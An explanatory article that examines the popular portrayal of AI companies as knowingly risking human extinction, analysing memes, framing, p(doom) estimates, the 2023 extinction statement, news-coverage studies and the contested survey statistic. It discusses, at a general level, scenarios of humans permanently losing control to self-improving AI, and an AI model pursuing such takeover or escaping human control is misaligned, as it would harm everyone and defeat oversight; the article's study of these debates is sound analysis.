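# AI builders portrayed as knowingly risking human extinction: the memes, the researchers' own views and the effect on public opinion

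## What the portrayal claims

Jokes, headlines and political arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly portray its builders as knowingly risking human extinction. In its plainest form, the portrayal is that they believe AI may kill everyone and build it anyway. Versions of it were circulating by 2023, when the heads of several AI companies signed a public statement about extinction. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly accused the industry. That week, Axios asked in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?"

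A reader can easily take that question as a single accusation. In its full form the accusation contains four claims, and each of them could be true or false on its own:

1. The builders believe that AI may kill everyone.
2. They build it all the same.
3. They do so knowingly, and for reasons that do not excuse it, such as money, rivalry or ambition.
4. They impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

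The claims concern belief, conduct, motive and consent. The Axios question contains the first two explicitly. "Racing" suggests rivalry, and so a motive, but the question says "we" are racing, which makes it less clear who is to blame. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces Coxon's own post, which clearly blames others: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post also makes the claim about consent, because "they" are taking the risk with everyone else's lives.

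None of the four claims is that AI will kill everyone. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* makes the accusation against DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although its author doubts that the technology will cause extinction. The article compares the companies to a man called Tom, whose chemistry experiments could, by his own account, kill the people around him. It argues that anyone who hears this has reason for alarm, even if they suspect Tom of lying. This only partly defends the portrayal, because if Tom is lying, he does not believe his experiments could kill people, and the complaint against him is no longer that he knowingly risks their lives.

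Some of the portrayal's claims can be true of a person while others are false. In 2024, Srinivas Narayanan, then a vice president of engineering at OpenAI, answered "I just don't know" when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* raised the prospect of doom, so a person can build the technology without holding the belief. Geoffrey Hinton, for ten years one of Google's AI leaders, holds the belief and has left the company. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke reports that AI researchers commonly reason that if somebody is going to build superintelligent AI, a person who thinks they can make it safe may be obliged to get there first. If that reasoning is sound, the claims about belief and conduct are true of these researchers, but the charge of bad motive is false. The claim about consent would still hold, since a well-meaning person who gambles with strangers' lives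 has not asked them. To defeat it, a defender would have to argue that the public has agreed indirectly, perhaps through elected governments that permit the work.

### Memes and frames

The portrayal persuades as a story and spreads as a joke, or what communication scholars call a meme. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a piece of culture that passes from person to person by imitation, such as a tune, an idea, a catch-phrase or a way of making pots. On the internet, the everyday meaning narrowed to jokes, images and phrases that users copy and alter. In *Memes in a Digital World*, Shifman (2013) proposed treating an internet meme as a group of items whose makers knew of one another's versions, and separated three things that people can imitate: the content (the ideas), the form (the wording, image or genre) and the stance (how the speaker relates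 to the message and its audience).

Stance matters most here. In 2023, company heads signed a statement calling for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Vice reported this under the joke headline *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, whose second half had the same executives "trying to find the guy who did this". The headline's content is the contradiction between warning about AI and building it, and its form is a line from a television sketch in which the obvious culprit joins the search. Its stance depends on who shares it. Vice quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who called the danger "very hypothetical", and the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the statement looked like a "media stunt". A reader who agrees with them can share the headline to mock the warning, while one who fears extinction can share it as a straightforward charge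 of recklessness. A count of how often people repeat the joke therefore shows little about how many accept its claim about what the executives believe. Shifman objects to talk of "viral" content for a similar reason, because it treats people as helpless carriers when they choose what to pass on and sometimes change its meaning.

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

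The portrayal of AI builders can be analysed in the same way. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* provides nearly all of these elements in its title and one-line description. The problem is a product that might end humanity, the cause is that the public lets companies hold such power, the culprits are "ruthless private companies", and the remedy is that the product should not exist. Other writers describe much the same problem but give different causes and remedies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points to market pressures rather than a particular culprit, citing shareholders, investors and bosses, as well as competition from China and between American firms. The remedies it lists include kill switches and other safeguards.

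Frames also work by omission. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200, but by 22% when it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same result. Estimates of extinction risk can be framed in the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, and added that otherwise "it'll go really, really great". A writer who repeats only the percentage quotes Amodei correctly but still chooses a frame. Entman warns, though, that a frame in a text does not necessarily affect the audience.

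AI builders also frame their own situation. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality*, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that four difficulties lead people to use frames, one of which is deciding who is responsible for AI's consequences. They also found that one of the main disputes in which frames compete is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

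### What "10%" can refer to

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. No lab says it wants to build a superintelligence that can't be controlled. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Coxon's phrase "self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Many of the worried researchers fear this most, because the process might outpace anyone's ability to check it.

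"Existential risk" covers more than human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), as a risk of an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This includes futures in which people survive but never recover what they lost. In discussions of AI, the usual example is a permanent loss of control to machines. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds a reason not to simply equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early.

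P(doom) is a person's own probability that AI will cause a catastrophe of this kind. The term began as forum shorthand around 2010 and entered the newspapers in 2023. It is a judgement rather than a measurement, and people use it for different events. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. The last assumes that somebody builds superintelligence and leaves out how likely that is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that people also use the term for AI takeover, human extinction from any cause and human extinction because of a takeover, without distinguishing them.

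Two people can give the same p(doom) and mean different things by it. In a hypothetical example, Ruth and Daniel both work on AI, and both answer "10%" when a journalist asks for their p(doom). Ruth means there is a 10% chance that AI will kill every human being within ten years. Daniel means that if anyone builds superintelligence this century, there is a 10% chance that humans will permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive.

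To compare them, the journalist would need to ask Daniel three more questions. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century. His unconditional probability of losing control to it is then 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. Suppose he also thinks that half of those outcomes end in everyone's death, which gives 3%, and that a third of the deaths would come within ten years. On Ruth's question, Daniel's answer is 1%. A headline announcing that two AI researchers see a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade would be right about Ruth and would multiply Daniel's figure by ten. (Daniel might protest that permanent loss of control frightens him nearly as much as death, in which case the 1% undersells his worry.)

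The same problem arises with real people. Axios reported, a few lines apart, that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure, at least in that wording, lacks the specific outcome and time frame of Hubinger's, so it doesn't follow that Amodei is more than twice as afraid. Axios also noted that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as a safety alarm.

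### Who "the builders" are

"The people building AI" could mean a few dozen executives or many thousands of researchers, and the portrayal is stronger or weaker depending on which it refers to. It is therefore necessary to distinguish four groups.

The claims about conduct and motive fit executives of frontier labs most directly, because they decide what their companies build and how fast, and they have the most money and standing at stake. Their beliefs are harder to establish because they speak for their companies. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers phrase their views to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

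Safety researchers at frontier labs, such as Hubinger, work on making the systems less dangerous. People who worry about extinction are presumably more likely to seek out such jobs, so their estimates are a poor guide to what their colleagues think. The claim that they "build it all the same" is also less clear when applied to them.

The other staff of those labs train models, write software, and run and sell products. Coxon was one of them. By his own account he had spent three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he had worked on the models' abilities. News reports accurately call both him and Hubinger "Anthropic researchers", but the label doesn't show that they did different kinds of work.

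By far the largest group is academic and applied AI researchers who do not work at a frontier lab. Some study medical images or improve factory robots. Researchers in this group give most of the answers in surveys of "AI researchers" about extinction, so the results cannot by themselves show that anyone is building superintelligence for money.

Popular accounts often mix these groups. Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement, including researchers, engineers and professors such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, but the joke headline mentioned only chief executives. In 2024 Axios promised "actual words from actual creators" of a technology that might wipe out humanity. It included the Stanford scholar Fei-Fei Li, but the "catastrophic risks to society" she described were misinformation, disruption of work, bias and loss of privacy. Goedecke goes furthest. He says in a footnote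 that he will use "AI researcher" as roughly synonymous with someone who thinks there is a chance AI kills everyone, which makes the statement that AI researchers believe AI might kill everyone true by definition.

### Believing, tolerating and endorsing a risk

Anyone who gives extinction from AI some probability, whether 0.1% or 90%, believes that AI could kill everyone. The belief also doesn't commit anyone to a particular course of action; Coxon, for example, held it and resigned.

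Tolerating the risk means continuing to contribute while hoping that the bad outcome never comes. People may do this for very different reasons. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, imagines an engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks that quitting would barely change the odds, since another company would carry on. The engineer also enjoys an enormous salary and the respect of important people. Goedecke's researcher tolerates the same risk to reduce it, hoping to build an aligned superintelligence before someone else builds a dangerous one. Both keep working at the lab, so an observer can't infer their reasons from their conduct alone.

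Endorsing goes further, and few people do it in public. It means regarding the replacement of humanity as acceptable or even welcome. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls people with this outlook "cheerful apocalyptics" and names the prominent AI researcher Richard Sutton as an advocate of it. They think advanced artificial life should go its own way, even if it surpasses humans. A writer who moves from "they think it could happen" to "they are fine with it" is accusing AI builders of endorsement. Sutton's views are evidence only about him and those who agree with him, not about Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both of whom signed the 2023 call to reduce the risk.

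## The jokes, quotations and numbers that keep coming back

### Altman's "great companies"

In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that great companies would appear in the meantime. Of all the remarks by AI builders, this is the one people most readily hear as endorsing the end of the world. Altman then headed Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that makes small investments in very young companies. He was speaking on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference, where Mike Curtis, then Airbnb's vice president of engineering, interviewed him. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported the highlights the same day.

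Even this first report shortened the sentence. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world*, from June 2026, gives a fuller wording, in which Altman begins with "I think that", puts "sort of" before "lead to the end of the world", and ends with companies "created with serious machine learning". Adding "sort of" to "probably" and "most likely" makes the hedging comic, and without it the remark reads more like a forecast. TechRadar describes the remark as a joke, and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, thought it was "at least partially in jest".

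Weinberger's list also included a proposal that the viral versions leave out. Altman said that in Barack Obama's place he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research and development on AI safety. He had also recently invested in a company doing such research. This part pleased people who already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, republished both remarks on 6 June 2015. In the institute's post, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, Galef (2015) pointed out that the sum was roughly 10,000 times the size of the institute's own grant programme, and joked about running Altman-for-president advertisements.

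In the same interview, Altman discussed why people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one. He said people are "more sensitive to theatrical extreme risk" than to the boring, slow kind. That is a fair explanation of why people repeated what he said about the end of the world and forgot what he said about a research budget.

By the time Tom's Guide examined the quotation in *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, people sharing it usually left out the words about great companies as well. Tom's Guide calls this missing half "crucial" and argues that the full quotation shows Altman acknowledging that powerful technologies bring both benefits and responsibility. That seems wrong. The missing words are the most damaging part, because they supply a motive. They suggest that he thinks the profits make up for the end of the world, while the rest of the quotation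 shows at most that he believes AI will cause it. The safety spending and the joking tone are much stronger points in his defence.

Without its date, the sentence reads in 2026 as the head of OpenAI talking about OpenAI's products. But Altman wasn't running an AI company when he spoke, so he can't have been describing his own conduct. *AI's Crossroads*, apparently a machine-written imitation of TechRadar's article, even says OpenAI's chief executive gave the warning "recently". Corrections can get the timing wrong too. *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026), published by a French news site in August, restores the safety spending and defends Altman against readers who see him as a dangerous millionaire, ready to destroy the world as long as there is wealth to create. But it wrongly says he spoke just after he founded OpenAI.

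The true order of events doesn't clear Altman, however. He said that AI would probably end the world and within months helped to found a company to develop it, which an accuser could reasonably find worse. Much depends on how seriously he meant the remark, and the joke alone doesn't show that. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* concedes that he may have been joking, but it also cites later remarks that are better evidence of what he believed, including his description of the bad case on a 2023 podcast as "lights out for all of us".

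### The Torment Nexus

Unlike Altman's sentence, which is a quotation that works as a joke, the Torment Nexus was written as a joke, about technology companies in general. Alex Blechman posted it on Twitter on 8 November 2021 as two announcements. In the first, a science-fiction author describes inventing the Torment Nexus "as a cautionary tale". In the second, a technology company announces that it has at last created the Torment Nexus "from classic sci-fi novel Don't Create The Torment Nexus". Blechman never explains what the device does, so the joke fits any product that resembles something in a fictional warning.

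Know Your Meme's *Torment Nexus*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, traces how the joke spread. Blechman posted it two weeks after Meta, the parent company of Facebook, presented its plans for a virtual world called the metaverse. In seven months the post gained over 35,000 retweets and 120,800 likes, and a copy on the discussion site Reddit got over 15,800 upvotes. People also began replying to technology news with it. When the cinema subscription company MoviePass planned to track customers' eyes to check that they watched advertisements, one user replied with a screenshot of the joke. In June 2022 another user applied it to Netflix, which was turning *Squid Game*, its drama about human exploitation, into a real contest. That post gained 60,000 likes in less than a day, about half as many as Blechman's had gained in seven months.

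None of those targets was an AI company. The joke came closer to AI in November 2023, when the novelist Charles Stross used it against wealthy technologists and investors. Willison's *Did you ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living* quotes Stross's complaint that they had read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Stross explained that science-fiction writers like the Torment Nexus as a setting for a detective story, but don't think Mark Zuckerberg or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz should spend billions on creating it. Zuckerberg's company and Andreessen Horowitz both put money into AI, but Stross's complaint covered much more than AI. *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller, 2023) quotes a passage in which Stross apologises for having helped "the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power" and blames science fiction for giving it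 justifications.

Blechman's joke fits frontier labs less well than it first appears. The company in the joke has read the novel and missed its point, whereas the AI builders in the portrayal understand the danger and go ahead anyway. The joke therefore supports the claim that they are building something they were warned about, but contradicts the claim that they do so knowingly. It suggests little about their motive beyond foolish enthusiasm. It also leaves out that Altman and Amodei have issued such warnings themselves.

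Other memes that circulate among AI researchers are about the machine and mostly leave out the people who build it. Know Your Meme lists two of these, the paperclip maximizer and the Shoggoth. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone gave it the goal of making them. The Shoggoth is a tentacled monster from horror fiction that represents a language model behind a friendly mask. A person can find either frightening without accusing anyone of gambling with human lives, and the paperclip maximizer's makers are at most guilty of giving careless instructions.

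### How p(doom) became a score

P(doom) has moved furthest from its original use. The earliest known uses are in forum comments by the programmer Tim Tyler from about 2009 and 2010. One was a jibe suggesting that anyone interested in p(doom) should be wary of asking an organisation that wants donations to save the world. Critics now similarly suspect AI companies of talking about doom to raise money. AI safety researchers were using the term in their own discussions by 2021, and journalists took it up after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023.

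People then came to expect well-known AI researchers to have a p(doom). The online show *Doom Debates* asks its guests for theirs in a regular segment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, uses the term in its title and cites social media posts for the p(doom) of the scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. In September 2026, Axios published a range of estimates. Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, had the highest at 99.99%. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, was at around 20%, and Hinton was at between 10% and 20%. LeCun, the founder of the AI company AMI Labs, gave no percentage and called the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

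Such a list mixes the views of AI builders with those of other people. Yampolskiy, whose figure is close to certainty, is a critic of the technology, and Hinton has left Google. LeCun builds AI but thinks the danger is remote. Of the people Axios listed, only Musk and Amodei both run companies that train frontier models and give a substantial figure, and both figures are far below Yampolskiy's.

Higher numbers from people with experience inside the labs were circulating that autumn, and they show what gets lost when someone reduces a view to a score. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports two of them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, provided that there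 is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition makes Williams's figure an argument for regulation, but it is easy to drop, and then he appears to be predicting that everyone will probably die whatever governments do.

Some of the strongest complaints about p(doom) come from people who take the danger seriously. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King argued that the term does little to persuade outsiders and has become a way to signal membership of a particular group. The risk depends heavily on how people respond to it, but a single number can make it look fixed. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

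Another objection is that people may change their numbers after hearing one another's. Suppose one researcher announces a p(doom) of 40%. A colleague has independently arrived at 10% but, out of respect, raises it to 25% before answering. Their independent estimates average 25%, but the numbers they announce average 32.5%. Averaging the announced figures counts the first researcher's opinion twice. A journalist who collects scores from people who have read each other's interviews has the same problem, which could distort the result in either direction.

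The host of *Doom Debates* has defended asking people for their probability of doom, though not the precision of their answers. In the host's view, the difference between 30% and 70% matters little, but the difference between 50% and 0.1% matters a great deal. More than a third of the show's guests don't accept that the probability lies between 10% and 90%. In one debate about policy, the physicist Max Tegmark put it above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball put it below 0.1%, and the host thought this explained much of their disagreement. Others add that some safety researchers are cheerful company and never mention that they expect a catastrophe until somebody asks them for a number.

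This defence works well for a conversation, where the host can ask what the guest means by doom, but badly for a headline or a list of scores. Even a carefully defined p(doom) supports only the claim about belief. Readers have to supply the claims about conduct, motive and consent themselves, and an employer's name beside the percentage encourages them to do so.

Altman now sees the numbers as a public relations problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him complaining on a podcast that "a lot of the people building AI" had been citing a 25% chance of destroying the world. According to the headline, he also regretted making the technology seem "scary" himself.

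### The extinction statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the executives' most quotable warning, a single sentence with no percentage in it. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it reads, on a level with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

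Taken alone, the sentence commits its signatories only to the view that there is a risk of extinction and that the world should give priority to reducing it. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign, because even a small chance of losing everybody might well deserve as much attention as a pandemic. The sentence gives no date and contains no proposal to stop or slow any work. It also doesn't mention that some signatories run the companies that develop the technology.

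The signatures make the statement useful to accusers, who can put its text beside the names of three company heads and make the claims about belief and conduct in one image, without altering a word. Vice did this in its news report with a joke headline. Capital Brief does it at greater length. It describes the executives as having listed "their own product alongside smallpox and thermonuclear exchange", although the statement refers only to AI in general, and it stresses that they signed voluntarily. A few lines later it brings in Altman's line about great companies. The combination is stronger than either part because Altman's line supplies the motive that the statement lacks, and the statement is sober, whereas Altman may have been joking.

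Supporters of AI safety use the statement and the executives' other warnings in much the same way as their critics do. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, an essay on whether the companies invented the fear of extinction for their own benefit, opens by observing that the leaders of the most capable AI companies have "all stated publicly that the technology they are building might end the world". Its author also compiled what technology executives have said on the subject. The observation accurately reports public statements by the leaders of the companies it names, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also contains nearly everything in the portrayal of AI builders as knowingly risking extinction, and a reader has to add only the motive.

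Later posts tend to drop the word "mitigating". The signatories were asking for the risk to be reduced, and a defender can say that this is what responsible builders ought to do. An accuser can answer that the most obvious way for a company to reduce the risk is to stop adding to it. That dispute is about conduct, so the statement's wording can't settle it.

### How often the news describes existential risk

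Memorable jokes can make a subject seem more widely discussed than it is. Analyses of news coverage can partly correct that impression, but researchers usually sort articles by the danger described, so their figures don't show how often writers accuse AI's builders of anything.

The largest of these studies is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. After limiting the search to national news outlets and discarding pages they couldn't retrieve, often because of paywalls, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that described effects of AI and to summarise each negative effect, which left 16,312 articles with at least one harm or risk. Two of the researchers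 classified 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and GPT-4o then classified the rest.

Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of those 16,312 articles, or about 1,180, which is less than 3% of the 42,853 articles the researchers began with. The category covered human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that works against human interests. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, in 32.9%, and environmental risks in 1.86%. An article could belong to several categories.

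These figures could be somewhat too high or too low. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's classification against their own, they found that it had put 14.6% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. They reported only the categories, including existential risk, in which it found at least 70% of the examples they had marked. The sample also leaves out social media, where the jokes mostly spread, and ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation.

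Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional share, at 9.0%, and Africa had the lowest. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), another cross-national study, also found that coverage of every kind of AI risk except privacy and security differed between countries.

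Smaller studies also find that existential risk is a minority subject in the news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, found that most had no central argument about risk. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, articles about short-term risks multiplied, while those about long-term risks grew more modestly. One of the long-term articles accused leading AI companies of playing "Russian roulette". Like the airplane comparison that other writers prefer, this portrays AI builders as knowingly risking human extinction, but it is a single example, and the study doesn't count such accusations separately.

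Worry about losing control of AI was also growing before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found both increasing concern about control and hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare, according to Anthis and colleagues.

News coverage of AI has changed more clearly in tone than in subject. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after the chatbot's release and found that words of warning had become much more frequent. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining which ones they meant. A reader who has just seen Altman's quotation may well assume the danger is extinction when the journalist meant lost jobs.

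## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

In early 2023 a claim spread that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. A list of famous people's p(doom) scores covers only a dozen or so individuals, whereas this claim made the portrayal look like a finding about a whole profession. The number comes from a real survey, but the claim leaves out part of what the survey asked and extends the results to many researchers who never answered it.

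### What the survey asked

The claim comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, led by Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts. The team drew on researchers with papers at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine-learning research, and randomly divided them between its own survey and another group's. It emailed about 4,271 of them in the summer of 2022 and got 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 536 people finished the survey.

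Later accounts often merge three of the survey's questions. In the broadest, which went to everyone, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapidly increasing human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Of the 559 people who answered, 48% gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, and about a quarter gave it 0%.

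Extinction is only an example in that question, and a respondent could have had something milder in mind. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that the team added two questions with more direct wording because the old wording seemed ambiguous. Each went to a random subset of respondents. Both asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One gave the cause as future AI advances, and the other as humans' inability to control advanced AI.

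| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% (81 people) |

Of the last two medians, the one for a catastrophe from failing to control AI is higher than the one for a catastrophe from AI in general, even though the second kind includes the first. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. Grace also points out that the median falls close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so few answer 7%. If 48% of a group say 10% or more, the median can be 5%, but if 51% do, it is at least 10%. A few people can therefore double the median. "Half of them say at least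 10%" and "the median answer is 5%" can describe almost the same set of answers, although the first sounds much more alarming.

### How the figure became a slogan

The claim was already circulating at the end of 2022, but it spread widely after Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* on 9 March 2023. They had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and were known for the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In the talk, they said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humanity will die out because it can't control AI, and that this statistic had surprised Harris. The figure comes from the survey question with 162 answers, but Harris and Raskin attributed it to AI researchers in general and left out the question's mention of disempowerment.

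Two weeks later, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay in *The New York Times* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), restored the mention of disempowerment but made two other mistakes. It attributed the answer to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". More than 700 people took part in the survey, but only 162 answered this question. AI Impacts had also invited people because they had published at a conference, regardless of who employed them. The second mistake matters more for the portrayal of AI builders as knowingly risking extinction, because it presents a survey of a research field as an admission by the frontier labs.

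Other versions of the claim varied in accuracy. In an NBC interview that same month, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, the presenter Lester Holt said that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which is a fair summary of the answers to the broadest question. Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Harris promoted the talk on Twitter with a picture of a crashed airplane and the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

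AI Impacts lists ten notable articles that cite the survey, five of them from *The New York Times*. One of those five, by David Wallace-Wells, has the headline "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". The survey is evidence that some respondents think AI might destroy us, but it doesn't show that they are the people building the AI they worry about.

### Whether the claim is false

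Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, calls the slogan "a FALSE claim". In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt called on *The New York Times* and *Time* to publish corrections, and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that only 81 people had given 10% or more. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin objected that the question had "a response rate of four percent".

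The 3.8% figure is correct as arithmetic (162 of 4,271), but it isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because most of the 738 respondents never saw the question. AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, and according to Grace and colleagues, over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. Because the selection was random, the 162 represent the other respondents reasonably well. The small number does make the result less precise, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for the 559 who answered the broadest question.

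The more serious gap is between the 738 who responded and the 4,271 who were invited. A response rate of 17% is fairly ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26%, and larger mailings usually had lower rates. But an ordinary rate still leaves room for a large bias. About 268 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if nobody else on the mailing list agreed with them, to 93%, if everybody else did. Neither extreme is remotely plausible, but ruling them out takes evidence about who replies and who doesn't, which the response rate doesn't provide.

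AI Impacts has some evidence on whether the people who replied were representative. Grace (2023), in the discussion under *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, said that the invitation had not mentioned risk and that most people were offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. For the 2016 version of the survey, the team had also compared respondents with a random set of people who didn't reply, and found their demographics similar. The evidence for 2022 is thinner. A reader asked whether the prominent logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone, might have affected who took part. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, replied that the team probably had no data on selection bias.

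In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the surveys, Grace says that invitations with different logos, or none, got similar response rates, though this wasn't a careful experiment. Similar response rates wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of others. A check from the 2023 follow-up is more convincing. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group, and people with a passionate interest in the subject can't have produced that median.

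This defence works much better for the 5% median than for the slogan. The share of respondents giving at least 10% could be somewhat inflated without changing the median, and for an extremely bad outcome that share fell from 48% to 38% in the follow-up. Grace's answer to the worry about people dropping out also relies on 2023, when 95% of respondents finished, compared with only 73% in 2022. If the 179 respondents who never answered the broadest question had all given less than 10%, the 48% would fall to 36%, still more than a third of those who took part.

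Critics also question who replies to these surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the follow-up and told *Scientific American* for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract junior people who are keen to be heard. That may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes.

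Weiss-Blatt also objects to the people running the survey. MIRI handled funds earmarked for AI Impacts, the project's other funders had shown an interest in distant AI scenarios, and Grace had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". These facts are a good reason to check the questions and sampling closely, but they don't show that anything is wrong with them. AI Impacts published its questions and anonymised data, which allowed Weiss-Blatt to check them. Weiss-Blatt also complained that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* did so in October 2025.

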